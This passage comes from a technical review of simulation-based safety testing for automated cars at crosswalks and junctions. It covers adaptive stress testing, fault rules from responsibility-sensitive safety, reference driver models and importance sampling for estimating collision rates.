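Both methods found collisions in all three scenarios. In scenario 1, the pedestrian almost stopped in the road and then turned sharply into the car under tree search, but took a smoother path towards it under learning. In scenario 3, the car hit the second pedestrian. Under tree search, the first pedestrian walked steadily for a while and then accelerated hard towards the far side, while under learning, the first pedestrian turned slightly at the start and then walked straight.

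Scenario 2 exposed a fault in the planner. The car ignored pedestrians until they entered the road, so it had very little time to respond to someone walking steadily towards it from the side. Koren and colleagues suggested extending the area that the car watches beyond the kerb. (In the other two scenarios they blamed the pedestrian.)

The search contributed little to this discovery. Koren and colleagues chose a starting point from which the pedestrian's average behaviour, walking straight on, should lead to a collision. One simulation with all disturbances set to zero would therefore probably have exposed the fault in at most 100 calls, whereas learning used 800,000.

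### Checking the comparison of the two methods

Koren and colleagues state that learning needs less than 1 per cent as many simulator calls as tree search. Their figures support this for scenario 1 (0.16 per cent) and scenario 3 (0.06 per cent). In scenario 2, however, learning needed 800,000 calls and tree search 1.85 million, so the figure is 43 per cent.

The tree-search figures are also larger than what one search used. Koren and colleagues averaged the calls over 100 runs of the search and multiplied the result by 100, explaining that a tester would need that many runs to have confidence in the answer. They describe no such multiplication for learning. Dividing by 100 gives the average for a single tree search:

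| Scenario | One tree search | Learning | Learning as a share of tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.91 million | 0.8 million | 16% |
| 2 | 18,500 | 0.8 million | 4,300% |
| 3 | 16.1 million | 1 million | 6% |

Learning needed about a sixth as many calls in scenario 1 and a sixteenth as many in scenario 3, but 43 times as many in scenario 2.

The two columns also measure slightly different things. The tree-search count stops at the first collision in the random part of the search, while Koren and colleagues describe the learning count as the number of calls needed to converge on a solution. Learning therefore probably found its first collision in fewer calls than the table lists. A fair comparison would run each method the same number of times and record both the first collision and the best collision found within several fixed numbers of calls. The published figures suggest that learning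 needs fewer calls when a collision is hard to produce, but they do not support a hundredfold advantage in general.

### How the reward differs from likelihood

The reward in this experiment also departs from the one that Lee and colleagues derived. For six independent disturbances, the Mahalanobis distance is

M = √((x₁/σ₁)² + (x₂/σ₂)² + … + (x₆/σ₆)²)

where each σ is the standard deviation of that disturbance. Under a normal distribution, the log density falls by M²/2 from its maximum. Koren and colleagues subtract log(1 + M), which they describe as a stand-in for the probability.

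The two penalties behave very differently. Compare a run with a distance of 0.1 at each of 100 steps with a run of the same length that has a distance of 5 at one step and zero at the rest:

| Run | Cost under log(1 + M) | Cost under M | Fall in log density, M²/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 at each of 100 steps | 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 5 at a single step | 1.8 | 5 | 12.5 |

Under the normal distribution, the run with 100 tiny disturbances has about 160,000 times the density of the run with one violent disturbance, but the reward ranks the violent run higher. The reward also understates large differences in density. The sensor route has 50 trillion times the density of the pedestrian route, but their rewards differ by only 2.1. If the reward were a log density, that difference would correspond to a factor of 8.

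The penalty log(1 + M) rises steeply from zero, while M²/2 is almost flat there. A program therefore gets a higher reward by setting most disturbances exactly to zero and making the remaining few larger. A sudden swerve followed by a straight walk scores better than a slight drift over several seconds, even if the drift is more probable.

Koren and colleagues write that sensor noise in the most likely collision should be very sparse and that learning reflects this. They fault tree search for leaving many small errors that together greatly reduce the probability. Under the normal distribution in their model, however, small errors barely lower the probability, so much of the pressure towards sparse noise comes from the reward. The most likely collision would still include only errors that affect the outcome, but the true density usually favours spreading those errors over many steps.

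The noise in the tree search result was not especially small, either. A random draw of six disturbances has a Mahalanobis distance of about 2.35 on average and lowers the reward by about 1.2, so 100 steps of ordinary noise lower it by about 119. Tree search scored −131 in scenario 1 within a limit of 100 steps. If the published totals are plain sums, its disturbances were at least as large as ordinary noise, as expected from a method that draws them with random seeds. Even an error of 0.3 metres is about one standard deviation in this model.

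Koren and colleagues recalculated the tree-search rewards with the noise set to zero, which narrowed the gap in scenario 1 from 69 to 9. This assumes that the collision would still happen. Without the noise, the car might brake earlier, and only a new simulation could show whether it would still hit the pedestrian.

Learning scored higher than tree search on the reward that both methods used. It is unclear whether its collisions are also more likely, because a higher score can go with a lower density. With the individual disturbances, anyone could add up M²/2 for each run and compare the totals to see which collisions are more likely.

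In the original theory, Lee and colleagues give rewards at every step the same weight, so that the total equals the log density. Koren and colleagues also depart from it by training the network with a *discount factor* of 0.99, which multiplies a reward by 0.99 for each step it lies in the future. A penalty 99 steps ahead counts for only 37 per cent of an immediate one. Training therefore penalises late disturbances less than early ones, which no probability model in the experiment justifies.

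### Recurrent networks and many starting positions

Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, removed two limitations of the learning method. The earlier network needed the simulator's state as input and had to be retrained for every starting position. They replaced it with a *recurrent* network, which carries information from one step to the next. Its input is the previous disturbance and the starting conditions, so the simulator can remain a black box and one network can handle a range of starting conditions.

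The starting conditions were the pedestrian's position in two directions, the pedestrian's speed, and the car's distance and speed. The car, for example, started 26.25 to 43.75 metres away at 8.34 to 13.96 metres per second. Koren and Kochenderfer divided each of the five ranges in half, which gave 32 combinations, and tested the methods at the centre of each.

| Method | Starts with a collision, out of 32 | Best reward |
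|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 21 | −145.80 |
| Earlier network, one per start | 29 | −139.38 |
| Recurrent network, one per start | 30 | −125.51 |
| One recurrent network for all starts | 25 | −98.85 |
| The same network, best of several starts within each combination | 32 | −91.67 |

The perfect score in the last row comes from an easier test, in which the network could try many starting positions within each combination. When tested at the same 32 points as the other methods, it found 25 collisions, fewer than the networks that learned each start separately. But it found higher-scoring collisions and needed only one round of training. With three divisions per range instead of two, the other methods would have required 243 separate searches.

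These scores use M itself as the penalty for each step. In the table above, M also ranks the violent disturbance ahead of the 100 tiny ones. The paper also gives the constants for a miss the wrong sign. As printed, the formula would reward the program with 100,000 for missing the pedestrian, so the sign is presumably a misprint.

Even the best score, −91.67, may have been far from the optimum. The pedestrian's position and speed in scenario 2 of the earlier experiment fall within the new ranges of starting conditions, and in that scenario an almost undisturbed run ended in a collision. If the car's starting distance was also within range, the search could have found a collision with a score near zero.

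### Searching without a miss distance

The miss distance guides the program towards collisions, but a tester may have no suitable measure of this kind, for instance when a failure involves several systems. Without such a measure, every run without a collision receives the same large penalty. The program can then improve its score only by choosing more probable disturbances, which usually leads it away from a collision.

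In *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) tried a method that had set records on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with rare rewards. Go-Explore keeps a pool of points reached in earlier runs and picks one, favouring points with a high estimated value and points it has seldom visited. It returns to that point by replaying the same disturbances, then explores at random. Their version identifies each point only by the step number and a rounded value of the last disturbance, so the program does not need the simulator's state.

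They compared it with tree search and deep reinforcement learning in three versions of the crosswalk scene:

| Version | Pedestrian's distance | Miss distance in reward | Steps | Tree search | Learning | Go-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 m | Yes | 50 of 0.1 s | Collision | Collision | Collision |
| Medium | 6 m | No | 50 of 0.1 s | Collision | None | Collision |
| Hard | 6 m | No | 100 of 0.05 s | None | None | Collision |

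When the reward included the miss distance, learning found the most probable collisions by the paper's measure, and Go-Explore did worst. In the medium version, learning found no collisions in 100 iterations, and tree search did better than Go-Explore. In the hard version, which covers the same five seconds in twice as many steps, only Go-Explore found a collision. So the advantage learning had in 2018 depended at least partly on the miss distance in the reward.

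A second stage then improved the collisions that each method had found. The *backward algorithm* starts a learning program one step before the end of a known collision and has it look for a more probable ending. It then moves the starting point back one step at a time until the program covers the whole run. In the easy version, where the best possible score was zero, this brought the scores of both tree search and learning very close to zero, though neither had been near it before. However, the second stage used batches ten times as large as those in the first, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computing. Koren and Kochenderfer sensibly conclude that finding a first collision and refining it are different tasks and may call for different algorithms.

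### Results on current driving software

The car in these crosswalk studies is easy to drive into a collision. Warner and colleagues compared the Intelligent Driver Model with a commercial truck planner in a highway scene where another vehicle merges in front of a truck. They added random errors to the merging vehicle's measured position. The Intelligent Driver Model collided in 40.1 per cent of runs, while the commercial planner had no collisions in 2,000 runs, which took 26 hours.

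After 1,000 training runs, the program learned through adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6 per cent of 300 new runs with the commercial planner, at a computing cost of about two cents per collision. It also caused a collision in all 200 runs of two variations in which the other vehicle merged five metres nearer or farther away. Warner and colleagues compared the program with a *diffusion model*, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into examples resembling its training data. They repeatedly retrained the diffusion model on the disturbances that brought the vehicles closest together, but it caused a collision in only nine of 300 runs, at about 52 cents per collision.

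The collisions found by adaptive stress testing were much less likely than those from the diffusion model, with an average log density of about −2,870 compared with −1,491. Differences in run length may affect these totals, but a gap this large means that the method did not find the most likely failure, even though that is its defined goal. Most of its collisions also followed one pattern.

The weight of the penalty for a miss seems to be part of the reason. In short training runs of 300 simulations, Warner and colleagues varied it and got these results:

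| Penalty for a miss | Runs with a collision | Average log density |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 45% | −2,465 |
| 1,000 | 72% | −2,124 |
| 5,000 | 55% | −3,951 |
| 10,000 | 96% | −5,360 |

Any penalty above the threshold leads in theory to the same most likely failure, but the learning program stops after a limited number of runs. With a very large penalty, it learns to cause collisions reliably without making them probable. The pattern is uneven, as the figure for 5,000 shows. Warner and colleagues say that the available computing limited their tuning.

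This is the strongest evidence so far that the method works on commercial software, although the test involved a truck and a merging vehicle, with no pedestrian. The program controlled only the position errors. At a crosswalk, it would have to find a combination of pedestrian movement and sensor error that leads to a collision.

Other recent studies of current driving software do not rank collisions by likelihood. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) tests Baidu's Apollo driving software by searching first for traffic conflicts and then for collisions. It compares its method with AV-Fuzzer and MOSAT on a straight road, and with Legend, which starts from accident reports, in more varied scenes. It measures how efficiently each method finds collisions and how varied the collisions are. *Exploring Critical Testing Scenarios for Decision-Making Policies* (Xu, Pei and colleagues, 2024) uses a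 large language model to propose scenarios and likewise scores them on how critical and how varied they are.

Random traffic can be enough to reveal faults in less mature software. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) describes a test of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on an urban route with randomly behaving vehicles. It revealed several problems, including a failure to yield correctly at a roundabout. The developers fixed one problem after receiving the report and acknowledged another, at a left turn, as a known limitation.

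### When a search finds nothing

Lee and colleagues found no near collision in 82 of their 100 two-aircraft encounters. They point out that, in such cases, either no sequence of disturbances leads to a failure from that starting position, or the program did not find one.

In the crosswalk experiments, some search methods missed collisions that other methods found. In the hard version of the scene, Go-Explore found a collision, but tree search and learning did not. In Koren and Kochenderfer's 2019 experiment, tree search found collisions at 21 of the 32 starting points, and the separate recurrent networks found them at 30. Tree search therefore missed a collision at at least nine points where the networks found one with the same car and the same pedestrian model.

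Tree search with progressive widening approaches the best solution as the number of iterations grows without limit, but this guarantee does not apply to a search that stops after 2,000 iterations. A search that finds no collision also doesn't give a failure probability, because the program chooses its disturbances deliberately and each choice depends on earlier results. By contrast, if 2,000 independent random runs produce no collision, the failure probability under the model is below about 0.15 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Warner and colleagues' planner had no collisions in 2,000 such runs, yet adaptive stress testing still found hundreds of ways to make it crash.

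Testers can evaluate a search by planting a known fault in the driving software, such as a planner that ignores pedestrians outside the road, and checking how often the search finds it. If the search finds it every time, then finding nothing in the real software is modest evidence that no similar fault, about as hard to find, remains. A search can also find collisions that are of little use to engineers. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that the original adaptive stress testing method tends to return collisions that no car could have avoided and to find the same types repeatedly.

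## Which simulated collisions count: fault, foreseeability and variety

In their 2019 study, Corso and colleagues ran adaptive stress testing on a crosswalk with two cars and two pedestrians, and had the search return up to 25 failures. They counted any approach within half a metre as a failure. In all 25 results, the leading car stopped well short of the crosswalk and a pedestrian then moved up to the car. The car could not have avoided these failures, and an engineer learns little more from 25 copies of one event than from a single copy. Corso and colleagues tried two remedies, a set of fault rules and a bonus for variety.

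### Responsibility-sensitive safety

The fault rules come from *responsibility-sensitive safety* (RSS), proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. RSS is based on the duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm others. No car can avoid every collision, since a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them from driving into it. RSS therefore aims to ensure that a car never causes a collision and makes up for reasonable mistakes by others. In plain words, a driver must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on right of way. A driver must also take care where visibility is poor, and avoid a collision if they can do so without causing another.

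Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turn these rules into mathematics through a *safe distance*. For a car following another in the same lane, it is

d = max(0, vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B).

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the response time of the rear car. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at a during its response time and then brakes at only b, while the front car brakes at B. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last term is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

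For two cars travelling at 11.17 metres per second, with a response time of 0.2 seconds, a = 2, b = 6 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the safe distance is 13.4 − 7.8 = 5.6 metres. If the front car is stationary, the last term is zero and the safe distance is 13.4 metres.

When the gap falls below d, the rear car must brake at b or harder once its response time is over, and keep doing so until the gap is safe again. This is called the *proper response*. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the result for this forward direction with KeYmaera X, a program for checking mathematical proofs about moving systems.

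The proof depends on the value of B. A high value covers more of what real drivers do, but also makes the car keep larger gaps. With an infinite B, the car would have to treat every moving vehicle ahead as if it were parked. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such values. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) argues that where RSS draws the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

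RSS defines a safe sideways distance in a similar way, and a situation is dangerous only when both distances are too short. The proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. The car must brake if it was the distance ahead, or stop moving sideways towards the other road user if it was the sideways distance.

For pedestrians, the rules also depend on who has priority, which on a residential street is usually the pedestrian. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a standing pedestrian a response time of half a second, and an acceleration and braking rate of 2 metres per second squared. With these values, the pedestrian could move half a metre before stopping, so a car must be able to stay outside a circle of that radius. For someone running at 10 kilometres per hour, they give a distance of about 15 metres with the same values, but their formula gives 5.2 metres, so the published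 figure looks like a mistake. A tester who copied it would blame cars for entering a much larger area than the formula gives.

At a crossing with lights, priority changes with the signal. If the pedestrian has a red light, the car may drive at normal speed but must still brake for someone who steps out beyond the safe distance. If the person steps out closer than that and the car hits them, the car is not responsible under RSS.

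### Adding fault to the search

Corso and colleagues used the forward and sideways rules but not those for priority, hidden pedestrians or evasive action. They labelled the car's behaviour at each time step as proper or improper. A collision counted as a failure only if the share of improper steps exceeded a chosen threshold. They also replaced the miss distance in the reward with this share, because they assumed that runs with more improper behaviour were closer to a collision that was the car's fault.

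The published formula has the wrong sign for this purpose. It subtracts a multiple of the improper share from the reward of a run without a qualifying collision, which would steer the search towards proper behaviour. This is presumably a misprint, since the results show a shift towards improper behaviour.

After training, each version of the search generated 1,000 sequences of disturbances for one car and one pedestrian, and only those that ended in a collision were kept. With the ordinary reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. With the fault rules, every collision included some improper behaviour, and in most of them the car behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the run.

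In one example under the ordinary reward, the car slowed down and the pedestrian walked into its side as it passed. In another, under the fault rules, sensor noise caused the car to keep driving when a pedestrian walked out in front of it. Fault under these rules depends on the pedestrian's actual position, so a collision caused by bad sensor readings counts against the car even if the planner responded sensibly to them. This is useful to engineers because, although they can't control pedestrians, they can fix the sensors.

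Some bad driving also counts as proper under the simplified rules. Corso and colleagues set the response time to zero and the braking rate to 0.7 g, or 6.86 metres per second squared, which gives a car at 11.17 metres per second a safe distance of 9.1 metres. Suppose a pedestrian standing at the edge of the lane steps out when the car is 8 metres away. The distance ahead is already unsafe, and the sideways distance becomes unsafe only when the pedestrian moves, so the rules require the car to avoid drifting towards the pedestrian but not to brake. A car that does nothing and hits the pedestrian at 11.17 metres per second therefore counts as behaving properly, as does one that brakes at 0.7 g and hits them at 3.9 metres per second.

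The full version of RSS adds a duty to take evasive action, but only if the action would prevent the collision altogether. If the car cannot swerve, the duty does not apply here either, even though braking might save the pedestrian's life.

### Rewarding variety

To obtain different kinds of collision, Corso and colleagues gave each new collision a bonus for how much its paths differed from those already found. They divided each path into the same number of segments, took the average position in each segment and measured how far apart the corresponding averages were. If two paths run one metre apart from start to finish, their difference is one metre. With the same number of search iterations as before, the results were:

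| Type of failure | Ordinary reward | Reward with variety bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Car too close to a pedestrian, caused by the pedestrian | 25 | 15 |
| Car too close to a pedestrian, caused by the car | 0 | 4 |
| Second car too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

With the bonus for variety, the search found two weaknesses that the ordinary search had missed. The leading car sometimes braked too little for someone on the crosswalk, and the second car sometimes followed too closely. Pedestrians still caused 15 of the 25 failures, so the bonus did not remove the unavoidable ones. Corso and colleagues left combining fault rules with variety to later work.

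Distance between paths is also a rough measure of variety. Pedestrians who walk into a stopped car from the left and from the right take very different paths, but the engineer learns the same thing from both collisions. Collisions with different causes, such as a missed detection and a slow tracker, can also have almost identical paths. Grouping collisions by the disturbances that were necessary for them to happen would separate these cases better.

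Du and Driggs-Campbell (2019), in *Finding Diverse Failure Scenarios in Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Stress Testing*, also changed the reward, in a scenario with a car and a pedestrian at a crosswalk. They used Monte Carlo tree search and reported more varied and relevant failures than the ordinary method found.

Four years later, Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) used human judgement in place of a hand-written formula in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*. They had people label moments in simulated motorway traffic as dangerous or not, and trained a neural network to predict the labels. The search then received a reward for reaching moments the network rated as dangerous. When the network was unsure, the reward relied more on the distance to the car ahead. In one of two starting situations, the median share of unsafe steps under RSS rose from 21 to 32 per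 cent. The experiment had no pedestrians, and the reward contains no probabilities, so the search does not account for how often the dangerous driving it finds would happen.

Testers using more recent generators designed for variety, such as the one in *From Conflicts to Collisions*, still have to check which collisions a careful driver could have avoided.

### Working backwards from collisions

Instead of adding a bonus for variety, a tester can try to sample the failure distribution itself, so that each kind of collision appears in proportion to its probability. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* does this by calculating v(s), the probability that a run now in state s will end in a collision. This is 1 in a collision and 0 at a safe end. For every other state it is the average over the possible next states, weighted by the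 probability of each disturbance:

v(s) = Σ p(x | s) v(s′),

where s′ is the state that follows disturbance x. The calculation starts from collisions and works backwards. The simulator then draws each disturbance with probability

p(x | s) v(s′) / v(s).

Suppose a pedestrian steps out with probability 0.01 and otherwise waits at the kerb. The chance of a collision is 0.5 if they step out and 0.001 if they wait. The overall chance, v(s), is then 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00599. The adjusted probability of stepping out is 0.005 / 0.00599, or 83 per cent, up from 1 per cent. If v is exact, every run that starts where a collision is possible ends in one, and different kinds of collision occur in the same proportions as in the original model.

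In the experiment, a car turns left at a junction, and each vehicle has 900 possible states. A computer can handle the 810,000 joint states of two vehicles, but five vehicles have about 6 × 10¹⁴, which is too many to solve together. The method therefore splits the scene into pairs, each with the car under test and one other vehicle, and solves each pair separately. A neural network then learns how much weight to give each pair's answer in each situation, along with a correction for what the pairs leave out.

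Ordinary random simulation produced collisions in 0.8 per cent of runs with two vehicles and 0.11 per cent with five. The new method raised these rates to 16.7 and 22.2 per cent. Its collisions were somewhat less probable than those from random simulation but far more probable than those from a search that drew every disturbance equally often. With exact values of v, every run in which a collision is possible would end in one. Rates of around 20 per cent therefore suggest that the approximation is still coarse, although a collision may have been impossible from some starting positions.

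Pedestrians would make this split into pairs harder. If a parked van hides a pedestrian from the car, the danger depends on all three, so analysing the car with only the pedestrian or only the van would miss it. The five-vehicle experiment also allowed only one vehicle to depart from its normal behaviour in each time step. A similar restriction at a crosswalk could exclude collisions in which a pedestrian steps out in the same time step as a sensor error.

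### Foreseeable and preventable collisions

Regulators, like the search programs, need limits on which collisions count, because they cannot require a car to avoid a collision in every imaginable encounter. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, forbids the system to cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. *Foreseeable* concerns what other road users might do, and *preventable* concerns what a good driver could do in response. Standard 2846, published in 2022 by the engineering association IEEE, covers the assumptions about road users that may be used in safety models.

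*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the targets in the draft of ISO 34502, an international standard for testing automated driving in scenarios. A developer can either set an upper limit on how often dangerous behaviour occurs, for example once in a given number of hours, or require the car to prevent any accident that a model of a competent and careful human driver would prevent.

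In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the car must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and that manufacturers must use simulation, track tests and trials on real roads to show there is no unreasonable risk. Virtual test tools must meet credibility criteria. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) says the rules take effect in January 2027, while WAM expected them to take effect within about a month.

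To decide what is foreseeable, testers can measure how people behave and exclude the extremes beyond a chosen percentile. Suppose recordings show that pedestrians' speeds as they enter the road are normally distributed, with a mean of 1.4 metres per second and a standard deviation of 0.3. The 99th percentile is then 2.1 metres per second, and a regulator could require the car to avoid every preventable collision with a pedestrian moving at up to that speed. A preventable collision with a pedestrian moving at 2.0 metres per second would then fail the test just as one at 1.4 would, even though the higher speed is less likely.

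Setting a separate cut-off for each of several measurements can exclude fairly common encounters while including extremely rare ones. If a scenario has five independent quantities and the tester cuts each off at its 99th percentile, the test excludes the roughly 5 per cent of real encounters that exceed at least one limit. Yet it still includes cases where all five quantities are at their limits, although the probability that all five reach or exceed those limits at once is one in ten billion. Ranking whole trajectories by probability avoids this problem, because one unusual value lowers a trajectory's probability much less than five do. But ranking requires a model of how the quantities depend on each other, which separate percentiles do not.

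Developers also have to include a foreseeable scenario in their list of tests. Waymo builds its list from crash records, recordings of human driving, its own test drives and a systematic combination of road users and manoeuvres. Before it started driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, it compared these areas with its first service area, the suburbs around Chandler, Arizona. Scenes with more than 20 pedestrians in ten seconds were 50 times as likely in San Francisco as in those suburbs. Waymo therefore added scenarios in which one person breaks out of a crowd, a scooter rider suddenly leaves the crosswalk, or someone jumps from the back of a double-parked delivery truck.

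Kusano and colleagues then checked the list against 419 simulated events in which the car had to respond to somebody else's mistake. These events came from test drives where a human had taken over. The list did not cover 106 of them (25 per cent), and Waymo added scenarios for those. An experienced developer had failed to foresee this many events from its own test drives, which is a reason to keep searching beyond the list.

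### Reference driver models

Testers use a *reference driver model* to judge whether a collision was preventable. They run the scenario once with the automated car and once with the model in its place. If the model avoids the collision, a competent driver could have prevented it.

Waymo's NIEON model ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict") represents a sober driver who is looking at the danger. Kusano and colleagues point out that no real driver always performs at this level, because everybody sometimes looks away. In reconstructions of real fatal collisions, the modelled driver reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 per cent when responding to another road user's mistake.

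Its response time depends on when the driver has reason to be surprised. In a laboratory, a light comes on and the clock starts, but a pedestrian who drifts towards the kerb gives no such signal. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes the solution behind the model, which is to start the clock when the first evidence appears that contradicts what the driver expected. The driver then gathers evidence until the need to act is clear. Kusano and colleagues use a straight line fitted to recordings of human drivers who had their eyes on the road:

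response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time,

where the ramp-up time is the interval between the start and the end of the surprising event. A pedestrian who leaps into the road gives a short ramp-up time and a fast response, and one who wanders out gives a slower one.

With an intercept of 0.4 seconds, a slope of 0.6 and a ramp-up time of 0.5 seconds (invented values), the response time is 0.7 seconds. At 11.17 metres per second, the model driver covers 7.8 metres before braking and another 10.4 metres while braking at 6 metres per second squared. The model driver can therefore avoid a collision by braking if the pedestrian appears more than 18.2 metres ahead. Waymo also simulates swerving left and right and keeps the best of the three outcomes, which favours the model driver because a human has to choose without knowing the result.

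Lowering the intercept makes the model respond faster, much like choosing a better percentile of human drivers. Waymo uses a lower intercept for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles, so its standard for them is stricter.

The test for San Francisco and Phoenix had more than 13,000 scenarios, and 48 per cent of them included a pedestrian or cyclist. Kusano and colleagues sorted the scenarios into 35 groups and required the car to do at least as well as the model in each group, on both the number of collisions and the number of serious-injury events. A serious-injury event is a collision with a predicted chance of serious injury of at least 10 per cent for an adult pedestrian, or 1.5 per cent for a child. The collision count leaves out impacts that happen while the car is stationary. This rule would exclude all 25 failures that Corso and colleagues found with their ordinary search.

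Waymo's car met the requirement, but Kusano and colleagues do not publish the number of collisions, so outsiders cannot tell by how much. Comparing results by group is also a weaker test than the draft ISO standard's wording, because the car may hit a pedestrian whom the model would have avoided, as long as it makes up for this elsewhere in the group. Kusano and colleagues defend this by arguing that beating the model in every variation is impractical, partly because the model is credited with the best of three manoeuvres.

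Collision counts can also mislead. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new version of Waymo's software had more simulated collisions than the old one. The old version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked harder and earlier. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and made no further changes, because the car still met the requirement.

### Collisions that these filters hide

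If a search excludes collisions that were not the car's fault, engineers may miss some that a slightly more careful car would have avoided. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 11.17 metres per second starts to brake after 0.2 seconds and hits a pedestrian who stepped out 12 metres ahead. Suppose the pedestrian had a red light and the car could not swerve. The pedestrian stepped out within the RSS safe distance of 13.4 metres, so the car is not responsible. At 10.8 metres per second, less than one mile per hour slower, the car would have stopped in time.

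Supporters of RSS can answer that it requires extra care where the view is limited, and evasive action where it would work. Neither rule requires the car to slow down for a pedestrian who is in plain view and waiting at a red light. A manufacturer may do more than the rules require. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) acknowledges that yielding may be the better choice even when its car has right of way, for example when another road user is careless. In one simulated event, a lorry ran a stop sign and the car braked from 44 to 31 miles per hour.

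Comparing an automated car with a human reference driver can miss defects, because the car should react faster than a human. Suppose the pedestrian appears 15 metres ahead. The model driver from the example above, with a response time of 0.7 seconds, cannot stop and hits the pedestrian at 6.2 metres per second. An automated car that normally responds in 0.2 seconds would stop with more than two metres to spare. If a sensor fault delays its response to 0.6 seconds, it hits the pedestrian at 5.0 metres per second. That is still better than the model driver, so the car passes and the fault goes unnoticed. A stricter driver model helps, and Waymo plans to make its targets stricter over time. Comparing the car with a fault-free version of itself would expose this defect directly.

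Percentile cut-offs have a different weakness, which is that they may discard the encounters that cause most of the deaths. If 1 per cent of encounters lie beyond the cut-off and each is 200 times as likely to be fatal as an ordinary encounter, they account for two-thirds of all deaths. An encounter with a child who runs out from behind a van could easily fall into that 1 per cent.

Some limit is unavoidable, but a regulator could still require the car to brake as hard as it can in encounters beyond that limit, and judge it by the speed of impact. A cap on the total rate of serious injuries, the other kind of target in the draft ISO standard, would count rare encounters along with common ones.

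Engineers can apply these filters most safely after the search. If they record each collision's probability, impact speed, RSS result and reference-driver result, they can examine the preventable collisions first and still have the others on record. The search may then need the variety bonus, or much more computing time, because otherwise collisions in which pedestrians walk into stopped cars will fill the list.

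## Estimating how often collisions happen in simulation

Engineers can rank and filter the collisions that a search finds and still not know how often the car would hit a pedestrian. Suppose the outcome of each encounter depends only on the random error in the pedestrian's measured position, in standard deviations. One car hits the pedestrian whenever the error exceeds 4, and another only when the error lies between 4 and 4.01. The most likely failure for both cars is an error of 4, with the same probability density. But the first car's failure probability is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ and the second car's is 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, about 24 times lower.

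### Direct simulation

In *direct* or *Monte Carlo* simulation, the tester draws every disturbance from the probability model, runs the scenario N times and divides the number of collisions by N. Each run counts as 1 if it ends in a collision and 0 otherwise. If the failure probability is p, this count has an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p), so the average of N independent runs has a variance of p(1 − p)/N. Taking the square root and dividing by p gives the typical error as a share of p:

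relative error = √((1 − p) / (Np)).

When p is small, the relative error is about 1/√(Np), where Np is the expected number of collisions. A relative error of 10 per cent therefore takes about 100 collisions, however rare they are. If p is one in a million, the tester needs about 10⁸ runs to see that many. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

A fast simulator can complete that many runs. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) describes roughly 800 million runs, completed over three weeks, in which a car with noisy sensors meets another vehicle at a junction. They produced between 1,017 and 1,892 collisions in each of four scenarios, enough to estimate the collision rate with a relative error of 2 to 3 per cent. Commercial software is much slower. Warner and colleagues' tests of a truck planner took 26 hours for 2,000 runs, and at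 that pace 10⁸ runs would take about 150 years.

*Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (2025) uses direct simulation of a scene with a pedestrian to estimate the probability that a car approaching a junction with a restricted view stays safe for ten seconds. The probability generally rises with the car's starting distance and falls with its speed. Each combination of distance and speed needs its own set of runs, which multiplies the computation required.

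### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* makes collisions common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. The tester draws disturbances from a *sampling distribution* with density q(x) instead of the model's density p(x). Each collision then counts as a weight instead of as 1:

estimate = (1/N) × the sum of w(x) over all runs that end in a collision, where w(x) = p(x) / q(x).

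If the sampling distribution makes a disturbance ten times as common as it is in the model, a collision under that disturbance counts as a tenth of a collision. The estimate is correct on average as long as q(x) is above zero for every collision that the model allows.

For the car that fails when the error exceeds 4, the tester could draw errors from a normal distribution centred on 4, with the same standard deviation of 1. The weight is then

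w(x) = exp(−x²/2) / exp(−(x − 4)²/2) = exp(8 − 4x).

About half of the runs now end in a collision. Suppose five runs draw errors of 3.2, 3.7, 4.1, 4.6 and 5.3. The last three cause collisions, with weights of 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.9 × 10⁻⁶. Dividing the sum of these weights by five gives an estimated collision probability of 5.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is already the right order of magnitude. With direct simulation, the tester would need about 32,000 runs on average to see the first collision.

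The number of runs needed depends on how much the weights vary. If runs without a collision count as zero, the average squared weight is 5.5 × 10⁻⁹, which is 5.5 times p². The relative error is therefore √(4.5/N), which falls to 10 per cent after about 450 runs, compared with about 3.2 million for direct simulation.

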